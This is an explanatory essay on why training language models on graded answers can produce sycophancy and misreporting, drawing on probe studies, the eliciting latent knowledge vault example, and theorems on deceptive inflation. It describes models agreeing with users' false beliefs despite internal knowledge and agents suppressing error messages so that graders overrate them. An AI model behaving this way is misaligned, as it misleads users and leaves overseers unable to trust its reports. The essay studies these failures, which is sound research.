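# Sycophancy, Hallucination and Whether Rewards Reach What a Model Knows

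## How models are trained on graded answers, and what it means for a model to know something

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn them into assistants by training them further on graded answers, but these assistants have two persistent faults. Sycophancy is endorsing a user's view even though it is false or unsound. Hallucination is making a plausible, specific statement that is false or has no support.

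Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that it must be Sydney, and the model agrees. A researcher feeds the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes the conversation, into a small classifier, which scores Canberra above Sydney. A person grading the exchange would see the reply but not the activations. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) opens with the same mistake about the capital and reports an internal signal of error in twelve openly downloadable models.

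### From predicting text to earning rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to each token that actually comes next. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert also gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The continuation named George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and some calendar trivia. So the model could already produce the right name before anyone had trained it to answer questions.

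For any prompt x, the model assigns each possible response y a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, this distribution is called a *policy* and written π(y | x).

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue the next-token training on them, scoring only the model's predictions of the response tokens, so that it learns to answer questions rather than write them. According to Lambert, this stage used roughly ten thousand examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024.

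Imitation requires someone to write an ideal answer, which is slow, and for qualities such as tone there may be no single ideal. Developers therefore switch to comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces two or more responses to a prompt, and a grader picks the best one. Graders were originally people, but now they are often other language models.

From these choices developers fit a reward model. They usually take a copy of a language model and attach a small layer to its final internal state, so that the network outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

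P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen by the grader. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all the comparisons, where y_c is the response the grader chose and y_r is the one the grader rejected. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

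The reward is thus an estimate of what graders favour. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports that people sometimes prefer a convincing response that agrees with a user's mistake to a correct response. A reward model fitted to their choices can learn the same preference.

In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters so as to increase

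E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely give. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how developers estimate it in practice from the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. They include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and an unconstrained policy tends to produce responses that score well for bad reasons.

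A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and a smaller β allows more movement. The literature is not uniform on this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the coefficient as β⁻¹, so in their formulas a larger β means more movement. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure.) They also give the exact solution for an idealised policy that can take any shape at all. With β in the convention used here, it is

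π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives a plain reply 80% of the time and a warm one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the warm reply higher by 1. The share of warm replies rises to 29% at β = 2, 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.25. The formula only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce, so a response with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward.

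Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, they draw N responses to a prompt and return the one the reward model scores highest. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains the policy on its own samples. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and makes each one more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the same ratio under the reference model. The parameter β has the same role as before.

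*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that developers of production systems rarely run this sequence as a single pass, since they keep revising the preference data, the evaluation prompts and the reward models. Training recipes have also become more elaborate. For mathematics and code, many developers now replace the learned reward with a program that checks the result, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got most of its reinforcement learning this way. In some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train several specialist models separately and then train one model to reproduce their outputs, which is called distillation. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had nine specialists.

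These variants differ in their reward channels, the routes by which information enters the reward. A learned reward model receives the text of the prompt and the response. A checking program, where someone can write one, also compares the response with the truth. The policy's activations don't enter the reward in either case.

### Truth, representation and statement

The Australian example involves a fact, a representation and a statement, which may not match. Canberra is the capital regardless of what any model computes. A model represents that fact to the extent that somebody can recover it from the model's activations or output probabilities. The statement is the text of the model's answer.

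A model hallucinates from ignorance when it gives an exact date of birth for an obscure mathematician and nothing recoverable from the model favours the right date. A model misreports when its statement contradicts its representation, for example when it names Sydney as Australia's capital although its activations favour Canberra. A misreport can also be true, as when the activations favour Sydney but the model answers Canberra because the user insists on it.

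Sycophancy is a different kind of category because it depends on how the answer relates to the user's view. A model that endorses a user's answer of Sydney may be ignorant or may be misreporting. Pandey calls the first case "blind agreement", in which the model does not distinguish correct from incorrect beliefs, and the second "registered-but-overridden", in which it detects the error but later computations still produce agreement. Training has to supply the missing information in the first case and connect existing information to the answer in the second.

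Shapira and colleagues define a policy's sycophancy as how strongly, on average, its responses endorse a false stance conveyed by the prompt. The stance may be explicit or implied by the framing, as in their example of a user asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. This definition makes no reference to activations. It suits a study of how training changes behaviour, but the average alone does not distinguish a model that deferred to the user from one that would have given the same false answer to anyone.

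Comparing a model's answers with its answers to a neutral prompt helps identify sycophancy. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), models had to answer Yes, No or Uncertain, with and without an incorrect belief from the user. A change from correct or uncertain to incorrect counts as consistent with sycophancy. A change from correct to uncertain is a separate category, since the model has dropped a right answer without adopting the wrong one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use a similar design with multiple-choice science questions. They first record the model's answer to the question alone and treat it as the model's "true belief". Then they add the user's preferred answer and a biography of the user, who might have a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, and keep the cases in which the model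 switches to the user's answer.

This is a good test of whether the user's view caused the error. It is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the first answer is also a statement, produced under a different prompt. A doctorate is some reason to trust a person's answer, so the biography may change what the model represents as well as what it outputs. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the model's activations during the second answer.

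*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) observes that there is no clear definition of the kind of knowledge that language models might acquire, or of the conditions for attributing it to them. Experimenters use operational definitions instead. *Inside-Out* (2025), for example, measures a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring function ranks right answers above wrong ones. An external function can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens, while an internal function can also use the model's intermediate computations. The model has hidden knowledge when some internal function ranks the answers more accurately than any external function does.

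In this sense, "the model knows that Canberra is the capital" means that a specified procedure recovers the fact from the model. It does not assume that the model has human-like belief, awareness or any intention to deceive; Pandey makes the same disclaimer about the word "lying". Such knowledge depends on the procedure, so failing to recover a fact does not show that the model lacks it, because a better classifier might have succeeded. Recovering a fact also does not show that it influences the model's output. Information is behaviourally accessible only if it can change the output under some prompt, sampling method or light training.

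### Probes, AUROC and calibration

The small classifier in the opening example is a probe. To build one, a researcher runs statements labeled true or false through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer, often those at the last token. In Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter model, the activations for one token at one layer are a list of 3,584 numbers. The researcher looks for a direction in the space of these activations that separates true statements from false ones. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, while logistic regression learns the weights that best separate the two. A new statement's score is the projection of its activations onto the direction. Probing doesn't change the model's parameters.

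Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes it as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

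Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how this figure depends on model size. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the decisive words, such as one saying a man was in the United States Army and another saying he was in the Marine Corps. With a million labels, AUROC rose from 0.82 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 0.944 for one with 72 billion. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its best result, while the largest needed about 240.

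A probe can predict a number as well as a class. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes probes that predict, at the end of each sentence, the log ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of the user's wrong suggestion. For an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, the predictions accounted for 74% of the variance.

A probe that scores highly may still be tracking something that merely accompanies truth in its training data. Bajwa and Poesio cite earlier probes that failed even on negated sentences. Their sycophancy data guard against one such shortcut. In one pair, a geography professor claims to believe that Bishkek is in Germany; one reply agrees and the other names Kyrgyzstan. A probe could separate these replies by detecting agreement alone, but it would fail on the 29% of non-sycophantic examples that agree with a user who was right. Probes may also fail on kinds of text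 they were not trained on. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary factual statements performed barely above chance, at about 0.55, on sycophantic answers. A claim about the Sydney conversation therefore needs a probe tested on similar conversations.

AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so halving all six scores in the example above would leave it at 0.89. When a model states its confidence, calibration also matters. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives 60 of 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, the gap for that group is 0.15. If it gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and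 gets 24 (60%) right, the gap is zero. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The model could reduce that figure to zero by giving every answer 69% confidence, since 69 of the 100 are right. Its confidence would then be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The original, miscalibrated confidences have a slightly higher AUROC of 0.58, counting ties as half.

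## Why a reward on answers alone does not single out honest reporting

Rewarding correct answers does not necessarily make a model report what it represents, even if it already represents, say, the capital of Australia correctly. Other ways of producing answers can earn the same reward, and some can earn more.

### Two policies, one reward

Let h stand for the policy's activations as it produces response y to prompt x. Neither a reward model nor a checking program uses h, so once x, y and the truth t are given, h carries no further information about the reward R:

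P(R | x, y, t, h) = P(R | x, y, t)

Rewards correlate with activations over a training run, because activations determine which responses are likely. But a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital gets the same reward whether its activations represent Sydney or Canberra as the capital. The KL penalty doesn't change this, since it compares only output probabilities. Two policies that give the same probabilities to the same responses on every training prompt get identical scores on the whole objective, even if they compute those responses differently.

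The argument also depends on there being an alternative to honest reporting, in which the model gives whatever answer it predicts the grader will approve. A model with this grader-predicting policy may represent the truth just as well as one that works out what is true and states it, but the truth affects its answer only where it helps to predict the grader.

The remaining premise is that the grader makes mistakes and the model can predict them. Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 questions and the grader is wrong about 10 of them. The model gets 90 approvals if it reports honestly and 100 if it gives the answers it predicts the grader will approve. The difference averages 0.1 per question, but it comes entirely from the 10 questions the grader gets wrong. A method such as GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, will train the policy towards the false answer on those 10 questions,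 just as it trains it towards the true answer on the other 90.

The two policies earn different rewards only because the grader's mistakes are predictable. If the grader instead erred at random on a tenth of all questions, the true answer would always be the most likely to be approved, and both policies would expect 90 approvals. With a perfect grader, both would earn 100. In either case the reward does not favour one policy over the other, and they differ only later, on new questions that the grader would have got wrong. How the model answers those questions depends on how its training generalises.

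The argument shows that the reward does not single out honest reporting and that predictable errors favour its rival, but not that training will produce that rival. Scoring rules for stated confidence are a partial solution because the highest-scoring statement then depends on the model's own uncertainty, but they require a check against the truth.

### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the best-known treatment of the tie in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions whose predicted footage they like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would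 look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the tampering somewhere.

The obvious remedy is to attach a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Researchers train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

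Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and predicts what a person would conclude from them. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but after a theft that nobody could detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the training labels contain a human mistake, the simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss than the translator.

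The obstacle in this example is that the loss depends only on the reporter's answers. The reporter has complete access to the predictor's internal state.

Better labels help up to a point. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then label what really happened. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator may exploit one that an observer hasn't considered. A reporter that simulates the observer then gets the answer wrong and loses reward. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred still gets it right. That reporter fails only when an attack depends on something no person understands, and people can't supply labels for that case.

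Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for regularisers, extra penalties that would make training prefer the translator when both reporters answer equally well. One idea is to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor. But the translator grows more complex as the predictor's representation becomes more remote from human concepts, and the simulator doesn't. Their example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The people in it cannot see single cells, only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of moving objects. To answer their questions, the translator must store the exact cell pattern of every object, while the simulator only needs to store how the objects behave. If the patterns are large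 enough, the simulator is simpler.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what is happening, while the simulator must work out from the footage what a human would conclude. The penalty can fail if the training set makes that inference easy. The simulator's computation time then stays roughly constant however large the predictor is, and a translator for a huge predictor may take longer. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a cleverly chosen set of hard questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

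They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on anything the predictor computes late, because the predictor computes the footage last. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, this determines that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber takes it. A bad reporter can therefore answer from an earlier stage of the computation than an honest one.

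Later proposals had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the situations that a person would think consistent with the footage.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe a possible predictor on which it fails, however unlikely that predictor was. Their counterexamples are good evidence that no one had a guaranteed method, but we can learn little from them about how often an ordinary language model would learn the human simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

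### Graders who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned part of this argument into theorems. In their model, a policy acts with full knowledge of its environment and produces a history s, whose true value is G(s). The grader sees only an observation O(s), forms a belief B about which histories could lie behind it, and prefers observations with a higher expected value under that belief. A standard reward learner that assumes the grader saw everything will infer

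G_obs(s) = E[G(s′)], with s′ drawn from B(· | O(s))

Histories that produce the same observation get the same G_obs. This is the same conditional independence as before, with the observation in place of the response text. Lang and colleagues prove that, if comparisons are unlimited and observations involve no randomness, a policy that maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, is optimal for this kind of training. J is the average of the true value G.

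Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. As an illustration, suppose a successful installation is worth 3, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −2 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts fail. The agent's true average is then 1 with normal logging and 0.5 with errors suppressed. A grader who finds nothing in the log has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the grader puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, the empty log looks worth −0.2, and suppression appears to average 1.4, against 1 for normal logging. Training favours suppression until the grader puts that chance at 50%. In simulations of their own version, Lang and colleagues found that the agent changed its behaviour exactly at the threshold they had calculated.

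They call this deceptive inflation. The grader overestimates the policy's results by more than it overestimates a reference policy's, and J_obs is higher. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the policy reduces the grader's underestimates but achieves less than the reference policy. Their example is an agent that turns on long, detailed logs, which the user doesn't want, because the grader would otherwise doubt that it had done the work.

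Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults must appear when a policy is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Compared with a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, such a policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its gap J_obs − J is larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. It can be larger only if the overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate is lower, which is overjustification. The result also covers DPO, because DPO fits an implicit reward to the same comparisons.

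Lang and colleagues showed that modelling what the grader can see may not repair the training, even on the generous assumption that the learner knows the grader's beliefs exactly. Some changes to the true values average to zero under the grader's beliefs whatever the grader observes, so they leave every comparison unchanged. If any such change is also consistent with values that add up from one moment to the next, even infinite data will not reveal it. In the installation example, a success looks the same with or without error suppression, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two, and the learner cannot rule out that the user prefers errors to be suppressed.

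Modelling the grader's view produced the optimal policy in three of four small tests where the standard method failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, since ambiguity remained in theory. Where no ambiguity remains, small errors about the grader's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't hold beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, which makes modelling the grader's view hard to apply.

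The theorems assume a grader who does not know which policy produced the history. An ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy and environment would make no error on average, even without observing anything, and J_obs would equal J. Real graders fall between these two cases. When they grade a factual answer, they observe the text, but whether the claim is true is part of the hidden history. An invented but plausible reference may therefore work much like an empty log, and its score depends on how suspicious the grader is.

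### What gradients reach

A natural objection is that training doesn't operate on answers alone. The optimiser computes gradients through the entire network, including the layers that represent the truth, and adjusts parameters in all of them. In its simplest form, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[r] = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

The factor ∇log π(y | x) depends on the model's internal computation, because it gives the direction in parameter space that would make the response more likely. The reward is a number that multiplies this factor. If the model answers "Sydney" and the grader approves, the update makes that answer more likely, and the reward is the same whichever answer the model's activations supported.

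"Reaching" what a model knows can therefore mean two things. Training reaches knowledge causally when it changes how the model's representations affect its answers. A reward reaches knowledge evaluatively when its value depends on those representations, so that misreporting a true belief would score differently from sincerely stating a false one. Training on answers reaches knowledge only causally. Rewards computed from activations are an attempt to reach it evaluatively. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023) is an early example that builds such rewards from probes.

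The causal sense is still important. In Pandey's registered-but-overridden cases, rewarding corrections could weaken the override and let the model use the knowledge in its behaviour, without any probe. But if graders approve of agreement, rewards can strengthen the override instead. Two networks with the same outputs may also change differently under the same rewards, because their gradients differ, so the starting point may well influence which policy training finds.

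### Whether honesty is the simpler policy

Honest reporting may still be easier to learn than predicting the grader. A model that has already worked out the answer can state it, while one that predicts the grader's answer must also work out what the grader believes. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* says that many optimists expect to find some training strategy under which sufficiently capable models generalise to reporting their beliefs. The counterexamples about remote representations are also weaker for a question about capital cities, where a language model probably uses concepts close to the human ones.

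But language models also contain much of what they need for the rival policy of predicting a human grader, because they learn from text that people wrote, including people's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter trained jointly with its predictor would almost inevitably reuse such a model of people. A real network could also mix the two policies, for example by reporting honestly about geography and predicting the grader's judgment about politics.

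Higher accuracy on questions that graders can check would not show whether a model is reporting honestly or predicting the grader, because both policies give accurate answers there. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* raises the more useful question of whether a model trained on answers that people can check stays honest where they can't. In the 100-question example, researchers would train on the 90 questions that the grader gets right, then test on the other ten and score the answers against a separate source of truth. Honest reporting would get all ten right, and predicting the grader would get none right.

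As a control, the researchers have to show that the model represents the ten answers, since otherwise it may fail because it doesn't know them. They also have to show that it can predict the grader's mistakes, since otherwise a policy of predicting the grader may give the right answers by accident.

Researchers could then add wrong labels to the training set and measure how many it takes to change the result. Christiano and colleagues expect any built-in preference for honesty to survive a small enough share of errors. They reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach honest reporting, error rates well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. A preference that survived predictable errors in 5% of the labels would be much stronger evidence that honesty is the simpler policy than one that disappeared at 0.1%. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* was doubtful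 and expected training for plausible answers to make them much more plausible but only somewhat more correct.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) offers mildly encouraging evidence. It compared methods for making models more honest, using a varied set of models that state things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on generic examples opposed to deception and prompts that encourage honesty were among the best. Because the examples were generic, this suggests that some honest behaviour carries over from one setting to another. It is weaker evidence about the tie between the two policies, because a model can learn from such examples without facing a grader who predictably rewards the wrong answer.

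## How a learned reward produces sycophancy

Graders' mistakes can shape a policy only if something in the prompt predicts them, and a user's stated opinion is a likely predictor. If graders tend to favour replies that share the user's view even when it is wrong, a policy can earn reward by agreeing with the user.

### What graders choose

This explanation usually starts with Anthropic's 2023 study, which tested five assistants, including Claude 2, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users responded to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a poem by John Donne to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could name the true author accepted the wrong attribution.

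All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined some of that feedback, using 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworkers' choices between two replies. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used logistic regression to predict the crowdworker's choice from these labels, so each feature's weight estimates its effect with the others held fixed. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Its effect on any single choice was small, since no feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about six percentage points.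 Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

Users are often right, however, and a good reply should then match their beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. The datasets were hh-rlhf; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. A language model rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The chosen reply was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, though ties were the most common result in all three.

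In hh-rlhf, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Much of the agreement that crowdworkers rewarded was therefore appropriate. For invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether people reward flattery depends on who is grading and what they have been asked to judge. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a dataset full of valid claims, which rewards agreement for good reasons, can teach a model that agreement is rewarded. A reward model that cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones would reward agreement with both equally.

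### Persuasive errors and plain corrections

Anthropic also tested the reward model that helped train Claude 2. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each being true. For each misconception, they compared a sycophantic reply that agreed persuasively with a bare correction and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply above the explained correction 45% of the time.

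The 95% figure probably overstates the problem. The sycophantic replies were the best of 4,096 samples, as scored by another Anthropic reward model, while the bare corrections were written by people and gave no details, so some of the gap must reflect better writing. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer. In that comparison, the reward model hardly distinguished truthful replies from sycophantic ones on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who did not hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

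Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. The researchers applied best-of-N selection to a version of Claude 1.3, with N up to 32. As N grew, the selected responses adopted fewer of the user's wrong answers and repeated fewer false attributions. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model repeated more false attributions and tailored its feedback more to whether the user liked a text. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. Any account of the mechanism has to explain why the same kind of reward can either increase or reduce sycophancy.

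### When optimisation raises agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the condition from their formula for the idealised policy, in which each of the reference model's responses has the weight w = e^(r/β). Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A = 1 if a response endorses the belief and A = 0 if it corrects it. The agreement rate after training is the weighted average

E_π*[A] = E_ref[A · w] / E_ref[w]

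Subtracting the agreement rate of the reference model gives

E_π*[A] − E_ref[A] = Cov_ref(A, w) / E_ref[w]

The denominator is always positive. Agreement therefore rises exactly when it covaries with the weight among the responses that the reference model already produces.

Let p be the reference model's agreement rate, m₁ the average weight of its agreeing responses and m₀ that of its correcting ones. The change in agreement is then

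p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The new rate of agreement is easier to calculate by multiplying the reference model's odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing response 1.0 and every correcting response 0.5. At β = 0.5, the ratio m₁/m₀ is e^(0.5/0.5), or 2.72. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. At β = 5, the ratio is only 1.11 and agreement rises to about 32%.

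The effect also depends on how often the reference model already agrees with the user. A model that agrees only 1% of the time would reach about 2.7% at β = 0.5, because it has few agreeing responses to reweight. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own answer, whatever the user believes, is nearly immune. But that protection weakens as β falls. At β = 0.1, the same rewards would raise the model's agreement rate from 1% to 60%.

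When β is large, w is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in agreement is approximately p(1 − p)Δ/β. Here Δ is the reward tilt, the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, agreement therefore rises if the tilt is positive and falls if it is negative. In the example, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.021, which matches the rise from 30% to 32%.

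Under strong optimisation, agreement may rise even when the tilt is negative, because exponential weights favour the highest rewards. Suppose a tenth of the agreeing responses are unusually persuasive and earn 3, the rest earn 0, and all corrections earn 0.5. Agreeing responses then average 0.3, so the tilt is −0.2. With weak optimisation (β = 5), agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29.6%. With strong optimisation (β = 0.5), it rises to 87%, almost entirely through the few persuasive responses, although a developer who compared only average rewards would have expected it to fall.

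Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. If U(y) is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y, agreement changes by

N · Cov_ref(A, U^(N−1))

Only the ranking counts here, so a tiny advantage can have a large effect if it is consistent. If every agreeing response scores even slightly above every correcting one, the selected response agrees whenever any of the N samples does. If each sample has a 30% chance of agreeing, the selected response agrees 76% of the time with four samples and 94% with eight.

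### How comparisons create the tilt

A reward model learns only from comparisons. Those that bear directly on the tilt are mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues summarise the graders' bias by the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins:

B(x) = E[log(P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁ | x))]

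The average runs over agreeing responses y₁ and correcting responses y₀ from the reference model. If graders' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two scores, so B equals the reward tilt. If graders choose the agreeing response in 62% of mixed pairs, the tilt is 0.5. In the worked example, this fairly mild bias is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 54%.

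The tilt B can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose nine tenths of the corrections are mediocre and lose to agreeing responses 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are excellent and win 99% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of all mixed pairs. But B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement, because the few corrections that graders strongly prefer outweigh the many that lose narrowly.

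Real preferences won't fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the tilt is still at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the outcomes of mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an error of 0.02 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, a bias above 0.22 guarantees a positive tilt. A bias of 0.22 corresponds to graders choosing the agreeing response about 56% of the time.

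Graders may favour agreement with a false belief because they find it more supportive, even if they do not share the belief, or because they share it and choose the response that looks right to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the responses, because the grader then shares the writer's misconceptions. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

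### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured the tilt on factual questions from Anthropic's tests. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 and to correct it in the other 64. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models and compared the average scores of the two groups.

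The tilt was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model. The range was similar across datasets and reward models. So the reward favoured the correction on most prompts. This doesn't determine the overall effect of training, because a prompt contributes more if its tilt is large or the reference model is about equally likely to agree with the user or correct them.

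They then divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model. As predicted, agreement rose with N on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the negative-tilt ones. This is a fairly demanding test because the groups were not based on that model's responses. The result may also explain how Anthropic found both increases and decreases, since the direction depends on the mix of prompts and responses. A checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than the corresponding supervised fine-tuned model, but comparing two checkpoints cannot show that the tilt was the reason.

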